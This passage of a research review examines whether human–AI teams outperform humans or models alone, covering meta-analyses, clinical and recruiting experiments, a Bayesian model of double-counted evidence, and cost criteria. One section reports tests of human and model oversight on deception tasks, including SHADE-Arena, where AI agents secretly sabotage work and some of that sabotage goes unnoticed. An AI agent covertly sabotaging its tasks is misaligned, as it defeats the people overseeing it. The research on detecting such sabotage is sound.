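| Team against the human alone | *g* = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | *g* = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Team against the better member | *g* = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | *g* = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| 95% confidence interval for the last row | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

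The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, and the technology changed greatly between them. Both still found augmentation without synergy, and that agreement is better evidence than either average alone. The shortfall looks larger in the newer meta-analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap widely and the tasks differ, so the table doesn't show that teams are getting worse.

### Which teams did better

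In the 2024 data, the result depended heavily on whether the human or the model was stronger alone. When the human was stronger, the team beat both by an average of *g* = 0.46. When the model was stronger, the team did worse than the model by 0.54. The experiments on fake reviews and birds fit this pattern, since the model was stronger on the reviews and people were stronger on the birds.

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains the pattern by saying that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the model. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it, and arithmetic accounts for some of the pattern, as it did in the seven clinical studies.

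*AutoAnalysis* gives less support to the idea that a stronger person leads to synergy. It found that teams outperformed the human alone by a wide margin when the model was stronger, but not when the human was. When the human is stronger, a team that outperforms the human also outperforms the model, so weak evidence of augmentation is weak evidence of synergy.

The type of task seemed to matter too. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams choosing from a fixed set of options did worse on average than the better of the person or the model alone (−0.27). Teams creating something, such as a text or an image, did better on average (0.19). The average for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that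 a model can fill in, while in most decision tasks the person and the model each make the whole decision, so one of the two decisions goes unused.

This suggests dividing the work between the person and the model. In 2024, only three experiments gave people and models separate subtasks fixed in advance, too few to show a clear effect. By 2026 there were more, and *AutoAnalysis* found that teams with some division of labour had higher augmentation and synergy.

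This doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Researchers choose how to organise a team, and they are more likely to divide tasks that divide easily. Those tasks may also suit teams for other reasons. *AutoAnalysis* examined each characteristic separately, so it can't identify which of several overlapping characteristics was responsible. It also made many comparisons without using a stricter threshold for significance, so some results will appear significant by chance. The link between division of labour and synergy had a *p*-value of 0.031, which is weak evidence given the number of comparisons. The results for model explanations are another reason for caution, since explanations were associated with greater augmentation in 2026 but had made no significant difference in 2024.

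### Whether people had a chance to learn

In most of these experiments, people had little opportunity to learn when the model was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for participants' opportunities to learn. Participants typically had a single session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no access to the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which participants found out afterwards whether each answer was right.

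Someone who never learns the outcome can't tell whether she was right to override the model. A radiologist who has worked with the same system for a year, and has heard what the biopsies found, might do much better than a participant on her thirtieth case. On this view, the meta-analysis measured people who were still new to working with the systems they used.

Berger and colleagues compared the studies with and without such feedback:

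| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | *g* = 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | *g* = −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those where the model explained its advice | *g* = 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | *g* = −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Across all the studies, there is only slight evidence that feedback makes a difference. The evidence is considerably stronger where the model explained its advice. An explanation can make wrong advice sound convincing, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and their interval still includes zero. Where the model gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

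None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the comparison is between different experiments on different tasks. Berger and colleagues say this comparison can't establish a cause. They also think it may understate the benefit of feedback, because most studies averaged early and late cases together, which hid any improvement.

In three studies with records of each case, participants came to follow a better-performing model more closely over time, provided they had useful signals. That brings the team closer to the model's level, but someone who always agrees with the model can only match it. To achieve synergy, a person needs to learn which of the model's answers to reject, and that probably takes far more cases, since a good model seldom makes errors to learn from.

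Many workplaces also lack this kind of feedback. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Even if the experiments are unfair to people in principle, they may still be reasonably representative of such jobs.

### Combining judgments across nine kinds of question

Researchers can avoid the problem of how people use advice by collecting people's answers separately and letting a rule choose between them and the model's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning about long texts and the detection of deception, all of which matter for overseeing AI systems. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, and each question received at least three answers. GPT-5-mini,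 a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence.

Xu and colleagues left out one source, on which the model was right 98% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining questions to adjust the confidence ratings and set the cut-offs, and tested the results on the other 952. They compared several rules:

- Use the model's answer if its confidence is above a cut-off, and the people's answer otherwise.
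- Use the people's answer only if they are confident and the model is not.
- Use the people's answer only if the model's confidence is below a cut-off and no higher than theirs.

The most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time, and the model's answer was right 68.9% of the time. The best rules for combining the two reached 69.3%. That is about four more right answers out of 952 than the model got alone, far too few to rule out chance.

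Always choosing correctly between the people's answers and the model's would have raised the score to about 78%, because the people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The rules couldn't find those questions because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong, and they used its answer at least 93% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then looked at the 122 test questions on which the model was least confident. People scored 28.4% on these without help, and the model scored 37.7%. Rules that combined their answers beat both when the analysis treated each participant's answers separately, but not reliably when it used majority votes. People's answers did help on these questions, but there were too few such questions to change the overall score much.

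Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their score on these questions to 38.3%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from copying the model's correct answers, which can't make a team more accurate than the model.

Another method split each question into about nine subtasks and gave people the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with long texts and factual searches. It didn't help people detect deception, because the model wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening, and nobody was asked to check whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

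People nevertheless seemed to have the most to offer on deception tasks. They scored 83.3% on the Hidden Agenda questions and the model scored 81.7%, a difference of one answer out of 60. The more telling difference was that people recognised social manipulation, while the model recognised technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents are secretly sabotaging their work, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations.

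These are the useful differences that synergy requires, but on the deception questions the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A router could instead use the type of threat if it could identify the type in advance, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

The participants were not experts, and specialists might have added much more on the hardest scientific questions. But GPT-5-mini was never OpenAI's strongest model, and by late 2026 the best models are well ahead of it.

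### Recent experiments that measured all three options

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time. Doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions did so 57.5% of the time, but GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

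The doctors with AI recorded an answer before they saw the suggestions, which shows how the other 20 points were lost. The doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right 178 times. The doctor corrected the answer 85 times and left it wrong 93 times. Only once did a doctor change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing an incorrect suggestion. But the doctors' first answers were right only 69 times in all. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong all 69 times and the doctors had overruled it each time, that would not have made up for the 93 times they rejected its right answer.

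Better-designed collaboration can narrow this gap. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI system. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% and 82% with these two approaches and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI system alone scored 90%.

The model's lead in such trials may overstate how well it would do in a real clinic, where someone has to obtain the relevant facts that a written case has already selected. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat their human comparators in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

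A simulation from Spain comes closer to a real consultation. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors talk to 260 simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation, but each doctor saw its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. Accuracy was 62.3% without the suggestions and 74.6% with them. The assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the assistant alone, so the study doesn't establish synergy. The assistant also depended on the doctor to ask the patient the right questions, so on tasks like this the model's score already includes some of the person's work.

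*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot in which people estimated the probabilities of real events. The score was the average squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better. People without AI scored 14.7, and four models alone averaged 5.5. The 42 people who worked with a model averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without AI.

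Nine of those 42, however, scored 3.8, better than any of the four models. Ming describes them as exploring what might upset a forecast while the model kept them anchored to the data. Another nine, who used the model to check a guess they had already made, scored 31.7, worse than people without AI. Both groups are very small, and Ming formed them afterwards based on how people had worked. The pilot suggests that a few people may achieve synergy in a setting where the average person doesn't, but that isn't much use unless someone can identify them in advance.

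In one clear case, ordinary people also improved on a stronger model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. People who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself.

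Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to conversation. They applied the same analysis to the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people saw fixed advice, and found that the teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI system got wrong. In a conversation, a person can question a step, supply something the model missed or ask it to try again. Part of the gain may come from these retries, since several rounds of discussion give a model more chances than a single attempt. A model that already checks its own work at length might benefit less.

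### What stronger models do to the chance of synergy

Suppose the organisation in the invented case replaces its model with a better one that makes 250 errors a year instead of 1,000. The person still makes 500 errors when working alone, and 150 of those are on cases the new model also gets wrong. She is now right on only 100 of the cases the model gets wrong, down from 700, while the model is right on 350 of the cases she gets wrong, up from 200.

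If she treats advice as she did before, she will keep about 93% of her right answers when the model is wrong, and reject half of its right answers when she is wrong. The team will then make 150 + 7 + 175 = 332 errors. That is fewer than the 450 it made with the old model and fewer than she makes alone, but more than the 250 the new model makes alone, so the team has gone from synergy to augmentation without synergy. To restore synergy, she would have to reject the model's advice in fewer than 93 of the 350 cases where it is right and she is wrong, or about a quarter of them instead of half. Even with perfect judgment, she could prevent only 100 of the new model's errors a year.

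Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that teams improve more slowly than models. They also tested a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 39% of the time alone, 32 percentage points below GPT-4o. When each model had a human partner, the gap shrank to about six points. If team performance kept rising at a fifth of the model's rate, the model would soon overtake the team. Two models are too few to establish such a rate, but the pattern is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' estimate that the best team would barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol at judging whether statements are true.

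In the theory presented in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the overlap between what the person and the AI model know depends mainly on the field, so it stays about the same as the model improves. If people keep counting shared evidence twice, the harm eventually outweighs what they add, and the model does better alone. People can postpone that point by learning to use the model better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the experiments so far. On decisions with checkable answers where the model is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse, except where someone designed the collaboration deliberately.

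The published evidence lags well behind the models. The doctors in the Spanish study worked in spring 2025 with a system built on GPT-4o, and the results appeared in September 2026. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which adds to the delay. Its average therefore provides little direct evidence about teams that use the best models of late 2026. On decision tasks where models have since overtaken people, the shortfall is probably larger today.

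For other kinds of work, the effect of stronger models is less clear. On creative tasks, *AutoAnalysis* found that people and models performed about equally well alone, which leaves more room for each to improve on the other. The 2024 meta-analysis excluded any task that a person or a model could not do alone, because it had no baseline for comparison. As models improve, teams may become able to do more of these tasks before models can do them alone.

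## Why a team can do worse than one of its members

A team can do worse than the person alone by choice or by accident. Team B in the invented case makes 70 more errors a year than the person would alone, which the organisation accepts because the team frees 700 hours of her time. In an accidental loss, the way the person and the model work together makes the results worse without any benefit in return.

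Team A is close to doing worse than its human member would alone. In 700 cases a year she is right and the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 650 of them. If she kept it in only 550, the team would make 550 errors instead of 450. That is more than the 500 she makes alone, and she would still spend 1,100 hours on the work instead of 1,000.

A team can also do worse than the model alone by accident. The improved model makes 250 errors a year on its own, but the team using it made 332, so the organisation would be paying for a person's time and getting worse results. It might still accept this if the law required a person to decide, but otherwise it has no reason to.

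The two simplest mistakes a person can make with a model's advice are following it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. If she follows wrong advice often enough, the team can do worse than she would alone. Rejecting right advice can make the team do worse than the model alone, but not worse than she would alone, because she keeps the answer she already had.

### Following wrong advice

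People who work with machines sometimes assume that the machine is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. This is called *automation bias*. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The two can reinforce each other, since someone checking a model's answer may look mainly for reasons why it is right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people checking answers from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In their first study, 192 online participants answered difficult two-choice questions before and after a conversation with the model. The questions called for specialist knowledge that the participants probably lacked. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers,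 which were meant to make them take the alternative seriously.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but it brought no overall advantage. GPT-4 was right on three questions out of four, so making people doubt all its answers could hurt their accuracy on three times as many questions as it could help. To work, a remedy like this has to make people doubt mainly the wrong answers.

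In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then did their own research online. GPT-4 also guided one group in checking its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. So asking people to look things up is not a dependable safeguard.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking with a model did better than either unaided people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer about questions they found harder, so this doesn't show that talking longer caused the errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy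 can produce synergy without anyone noticing a mistake by the model, but it stops working once the model can also answer the questions people know. It could also explain some of the gains that Riedl and Weidmann attributed to conversation.

Explanations of a model's output do not seem to reduce over-reliance, and in some studies they increased it, according to the research reviewed in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*.

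### Rejecting right advice

The opposite mistake, *under-reliance*, did more damage in several of the experiments described so far. For example, the doctors who diagnosed kidney cases with GPT-5 rejected its correct answers slightly more often than they adopted them.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues helps to explain why people do this. In its first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and saw GPT-4o's probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed GPT-4o. These averages are close only because a gain and a loss cancelled out. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. When it was confident, they lost much of the accuracy they would have gained by following it.

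The cause seems to have been participants' overconfidence in their own judgment, not distrust of the model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants gave GPT-4o's probabilities about the right weight. But 29% of the statements participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The overconfidence was worst among people who hadn't looked anything up. If overconfidence is the cause, telling people how accurate the model is won't help much, because they already trust it about the right amount.

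To test whether dividing the cases would help, they used the first-stage results to predict how well five arrangements would work, and then tried all five on new participants. These were the predictions:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the model | 67.3% |
| People decide everything and see whether the model's probability is low, middling or high | 73.2% |
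| People decide everything and see the model's exact probability | 73.5% |
| The model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% |
| The model decides confident cases; people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% |

All five results came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. As predicted, letting the model decide the cases it was confident about worked best, but it was only slightly better than giving people advice on every case. Most of the remaining errors had other causes. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers to mistakes in combining the evidence. Many of the others probably occurred because neither the person nor GPT-4o knew enough.

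### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can misjudge a case even when she takes an AI system's advice seriously and has a fair idea of how good it is. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the patients who have it, and each wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%. But if the AI system flags exactly the patients that the doctor flags, because both respond to the same shadow on a scan, the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the second flag as independent confirmation will then be far too sure that the patient has the disease.

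This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when it makes advice harmful. In its main model, the task is to estimate a number, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. *Precision* is one divided by the variance, so a more precise source of information has less noise. The model needs four quantities:

- $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everyone knows before seeing any evidence.
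- $\tau_H$ is the precision of the person's information.
- $\tau_M$ is the precision of the model's information.
- $\lambda$ is the overlap, the share of the model's clues that the person already has.

Precisions add up when sources are independent, so the expected losses of the human alone and the model alone are

$$L_H=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H}, \qquad L_M=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_M}.$$

The person with advice weights each source by its precision, which would be right if the sources were independent. With $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_M$, her loss would then be $1/T$. But the noise in the shared clues pushes her estimate and the model's in the same direction, which adds a second term:

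$$L_{\text{team}}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_M}{T^2}.$$

Comparing this with $L_H$ shows that advice makes her worse than she would be alone when

$$\tau_M<(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H).$$

Advice always helps if she already has less than half of the model's clues, because the right-hand side is then negative. If she has more than half, advice from a weak model hurts.

The model alone beats the person with advice when

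$$2\lambda\tau_M(\tau_0+\tau_M)>\tau_H T.$$

The model's precision at which the two sides are equal is the *automation threshold*. There is room for synergy below it only if the overlap is less than

$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}.$$

In this example, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are 1 and the overlap is 0.67, so the person already has about two thirds of the model's clues. Synergy is possible because the overlap is below $\bar\lambda$, which is 0.75. Advice hurts her if the model's precision is below 0.68, and the model alone is best if its precision is above 1.10. The table gives the expected loss at three levels of the model's precision, so lower is better.

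| Model's precision | Human alone | Model alone | Person with advice | Person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

In the first row, the new information in the advice cuts her loss by 0.017, but double counting adds 0.024, so she does slightly worse than she would without the advice. In the last row, she does better with advice than alone, but nearly 10% worse than the model does without her.

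With these numbers, weak advice raises her loss by at most about 2%, but at an overlap of 0.85 the increase can reach about 7%. The larger danger is that an organisation keeps a person in charge of a model that has passed the automation threshold.

The last column shows that a person who allowed for the overlap would beat both the human alone and the model alone in every row. But she would need to know how often the model's clues are also hers, and most people have no way of finding out. The paper proposes training people to recognise the overlap, designing screens that separate new evidence from old, and training models to predict what people miss. All three proposals follow from the theory, but the paper reports no experiments testing them.

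### Radiologists with chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for these mistakes in a separate experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. Along with the X-ray, they saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Some radiologists read the same X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The researchers compared the answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, since most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

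The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI system would have been more accurate than 86%. When the radiologists saw the AI system's probabilities, the gap between their answers and its own shrank by 18%, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' judgment. They became more accurate when the AI system gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The clinical history, which the AI system didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

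To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, where a weight of 1 means counting the evidence in full. The radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI system's evidence only 0.26. At that weight, AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of an abnormality by 10 would have multiplied them by less than 2. The radiologists also treated the AI system's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

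Giving the AI system too little weight can't explain why its predictions sometimes made radiologists worse. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still improves her estimate by moving it in the right direction, just not far enough. But if she ignores the overlap between the system's evidence and her own, she can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 40%. The AI system's estimate from the same X-ray is 25%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the system's lower figure already takes the shadow into account. But 25% is well above the usual 10%, so if she treats it as separate evidence of an abnormality, she will raise her estimate from 40% to 67%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would still raise it, to about 48%.

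They estimate that in 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap would lead the radiologist to adjust their assessment in the wrong direction. On those readings, seeing the AI system's predictions increased the average error by 0.042, whereas ideal use of the predictions would have reduced it by 0.085. The average error across all readings was 0.22.

Offering some radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus, with better odds for more accurate answers, made no significant difference to the effect of the AI system. All the radiologists had read about the system's performance and seen its output for 50 example patients beforehand. This clearly wasn't enough, but nobody tested whether longer training would be. It may also be difficult to choose the right radiologists. About 48% of them improved with the AI system, but neither experience nor accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues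 cite a later analysis in which radiologists with a better idea of their own accuracy gained more.

They also calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI system. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, radiologists would read about half the cases even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, and would read most of those without seeing the AI system's prediction. This would reduce the harm from wrong decisions compared with having a radiologist read every case alone, and would save an average of about $4.90 per case, given that each reading costs $10. These figures are estimates from the experimental data and assume that radiologists would read a selected half of the cases as well as they read the full mix. No one has tried the arrangement in practice.

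The AI system dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. A registry entry for one of the trials, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), gives the trial's dates as January to May 2022. The 78% figure is therefore no guide to current systems. The mistakes in combining evidence may have changed less, since they come from people's habits of reasoning. But a system that also used the clinical history would have more of the same information as the radiologist.

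### Paying less attention

A person may also put less work into a case because she expects the model to get it right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, uses a simple theory to explain how a better model could produce a worse team. Suppose that a person is always right when she checks a case, but that avoiding the effort of checking is worth 10% as much to her as a right answer. She will accept the model's answer whenever it is more than 90% likely to be right. If every answer is 85% likely to be right, she checks them all and the team makes no errors. With a better model, whose answers are each 92% likely to be right, she checks none and the team gets 8% wrong.

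Her choice makes sense for her, since on average she would lose more by checking than she does from the errors. But an organisation that employs her to catch those errors suffers an unintended loss. The example exaggerates the effect, because real people also make mistakes when they check.

Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview, and the applicants' scores in an international skills survey determined the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no model or a model that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their model was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted. All could earn a bonus for accuracy. The results below allow for differences between the recruiters in each group.

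| Model's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% model spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% model, and were no more accurate. There is only thin evidence that they did worse, although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker model outperformed those with the better one. The difference in accuracy was one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a scale that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, the difference was larger but only just statistically significant. Recruiters with the 85% model also didn't spend significantly less time than those with no model, so the weaker model seems to have made people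 work longer, rather than the better model making them less attentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects on more basic grounds that if the recruiters with the 85% model had really stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. Their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones by about 11 per 100 applications. Recruiters with the perfect model rejected about 15% of its recommendations, all wrongly. On this reading, the experiment is better evidence of under-reliance than of inattention. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between recruiters with the two imperfect models would replicate. Besides different accuracy figures, the recruiters read that one model had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording could be responsible for any effect.

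The fact-checking experiment gives clearer evidence of reduced effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues found that this reduction in time had only a small effect on the quality of people's own information. It may even be sensible, since the model is least likely to need correcting when it is certain, provided its certainty is justified.

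Dell'Acqua tested only one remedy for inattention, giving people a weaker model, and it isn't attractive. The recruiters with the weaker model only matched that model's own accuracy, and took 50% longer than those with no model. If the organisation can let a model decide, the 85% model alone is better and needs no recruiters. HBS AI Institute suggests instead that designers flag borderline cases as uncertain, or ask people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. The recruiter experiment tested neither. Withholding the model's exact probability to keep people alert did not help the fact-checkers, who did about as well with three broad levels as with the exact figure.

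Slackening can also turn one kind of team into another without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the person in Team A starts to accept the model's answer on all 7,000 cases where it is confident. The team now makes 210 errors on those cases, as Team B does, instead of the 140 she would make alone. She still has to open every case, and the organisation still believes that someone is checking them. With Team B, the organisation would know that no one checks those cases and could use the hours saved. Over months, a person who stops checking may also lose some of the skill she needs to start again.

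### The time and attention that teamwork takes

Even a team that makes no extra errors can do worse than one of its members if working together takes longer. The radiologists took 4% longer, or about seven seconds a patient, when they saw the AI system's predictions. That is a small delay, but on average they were no more accurate. The recruiters with the weaker model spent ten more seconds on each application and were three percentage points more accurate than those with no model. The model would have done as well by itself, so the gain did not justify the extra time.

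Advice also takes attention away from the case. If someone has to work out what a probability of 62% means and how it fits with what she has already seen, she has less time to look at the scan.

The remedy that has been tested is giving people less advice. In the fact-checking experiment, leaving out the advice on the cases that went to people made no detectable difference to accuracy, so an organisation that divides the cases may be able to omit it and save people the time of reading it.

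## The semi-automation criterion: trading some quality for human time

So far the invented organisation has simply assumed that the 700 hours Team B saves are worth its 70 extra errors. To check, it has to decide how much an error matters compared with an hour of work. If an error costs $k$ and an hour costs $w$, the team has to pass two tests:

$$k(E_M-E_T) > w\,W_T \quad \text{(against the model alone)}$$

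$$w(W_H-W_T) > k(E_T-E_H) \quad \text{(against the human alone)}$$

Using the team instead of the model alone is justified only if the errors the person prevents are worth the hours she spends. This is stricter than the earlier definition, which required only that the team make fewer errors than the model. A team that used 300 hours a year to prevent a single error would meet that definition, but hardly anyone would pay for it. Using the team instead of the person alone is justified only if the hours saved are worth more than any extra errors.

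Team B prevents 430 of the model's errors with 300 hours of work, so it passes the test against the model if an error costs more than about $0.7w$, or 42 minutes of work. It passes the test against the person if an error costs less than $10w$, or ten hours of work. (Clinical trials usually avoid naming a price, and instead fix in advance the largest loss of quality they would accept.)

### Pricing the invented case

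A team that passes both tests beats each of its members, but another team might be better. The organisation can compare all four arrangements by their total yearly cost, $kE + wW$. The table uses a cost of \$40 per hour.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Error costs \$20 | Error costs \$100 | Error costs \$300 | Error costs \$500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $500k + 1{,}000w$ | \$50,000 | \$90,000 | \$190,000 | \$290,000 |
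| Model alone | $1{,}000k$ | \$20,000 | \$100,000 | \$300,000 | \$500,000 |
| Team A | $450k + 1{,}100w$ | \$53,000 | \$89,000 | \$179,000 | \$269,000 |
| Team B | $570k + 300w$ | \$23,400 | \$69,000 | \$183,000 | \$297,000 |

The model alone is cheapest when an error costs less than about $0.7w$, and Team B is cheapest when an error costs between about $0.7w$ and $6.7w$. Above about $6.7w$, Team A is cheapest, because the 120 more errors it prevents than Team B would cost more than the 800 extra hours it takes.

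The human alone is never the cheapest option while Team A is available. If the organisation cannot build Team A, perhaps because the person ignores advice, Team B stays cheapest up to $10w$, and the human alone is cheapest above that.

These totals leave out the cost of building and running the model, which can change the result. If the model cost \$10,000 a year, Team B would still be \$11,000 cheaper than the human alone at \$100 per error, but \$3,000 more expensive at \$300 per error.

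### One criterion instead of two

Once the organisation has put a price on human time, it no longer needs separate criteria for synergy and semi-automation. It can choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost. A team is justified if it costs less than the human alone, the model alone and any other available team. If human time is free ($w = 0$), the best arrangement is the one that makes the fewest errors, as in the synergy criterion.

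The single criterion rules out teams that achieve synergy but aren't worth using. Team A makes fewer errors than either the human or the model alone, but if an error costs the same as an hour of work, the team costs $1{,}550w$ a year, compared with $1{,}500w$ for the human and $1{,}000w$ for the model.

The semi-automation criterion also helps with interpreting the experimental evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their negative finding about the average team to "the performance dimensions the researchers studied", and a study that measured only accuracy would have missed any time the team saved. Saved time could justify a team that performed worse than the person alone, but not one that performed worse than the model alone, because the model alone needs no human time.

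Health economists already make this kind of comparison. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* projects the effects of three changes to breast screening in the UK, where two people now read each mammogram. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and values each QALY at £20,000. The last column of the table below combines the cost and health figures.

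| Who reads the mammogram | Change in cost per woman | QALYs gained per woman | Net benefit per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 | about £162 |
| One person and AI | −£31 | 0.00019 | about £35 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | 0.00023 | about −£68 |

A single reader working with AI produces the most health of the arrangements compared, but ranks last on cost-effectiveness. The extra 0.0001 QALY it gains over AI alone is worth about £2 and costs £129. Adding the reader would be cost-effective only if a QALY were worth more than £1 million. These figures are projections from a simulation, not results from a programme that has stopped using readers.

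Placing a higher value on quality can favour AI alone over a person working with AI. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* finds that AI-assisted reading is the best value when a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is worth less than about 30,000 Singapore dollars. Above roughly 35,000 to 40,000 dollars, AI alone is better because it detects more cancers in that analysis.

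A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. When a hospital adopts something like Team B, the hospital gains the 700 hours, while 70 more patients get a wrong answer. Nobody can simply measure the ratio of $k$ to $w$, either, and two managers who agree on every count of errors and hours may choose differently because they weigh errors differently. A single $k$ also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a false alarm or a missed tumour.

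### Charging a team for its effort

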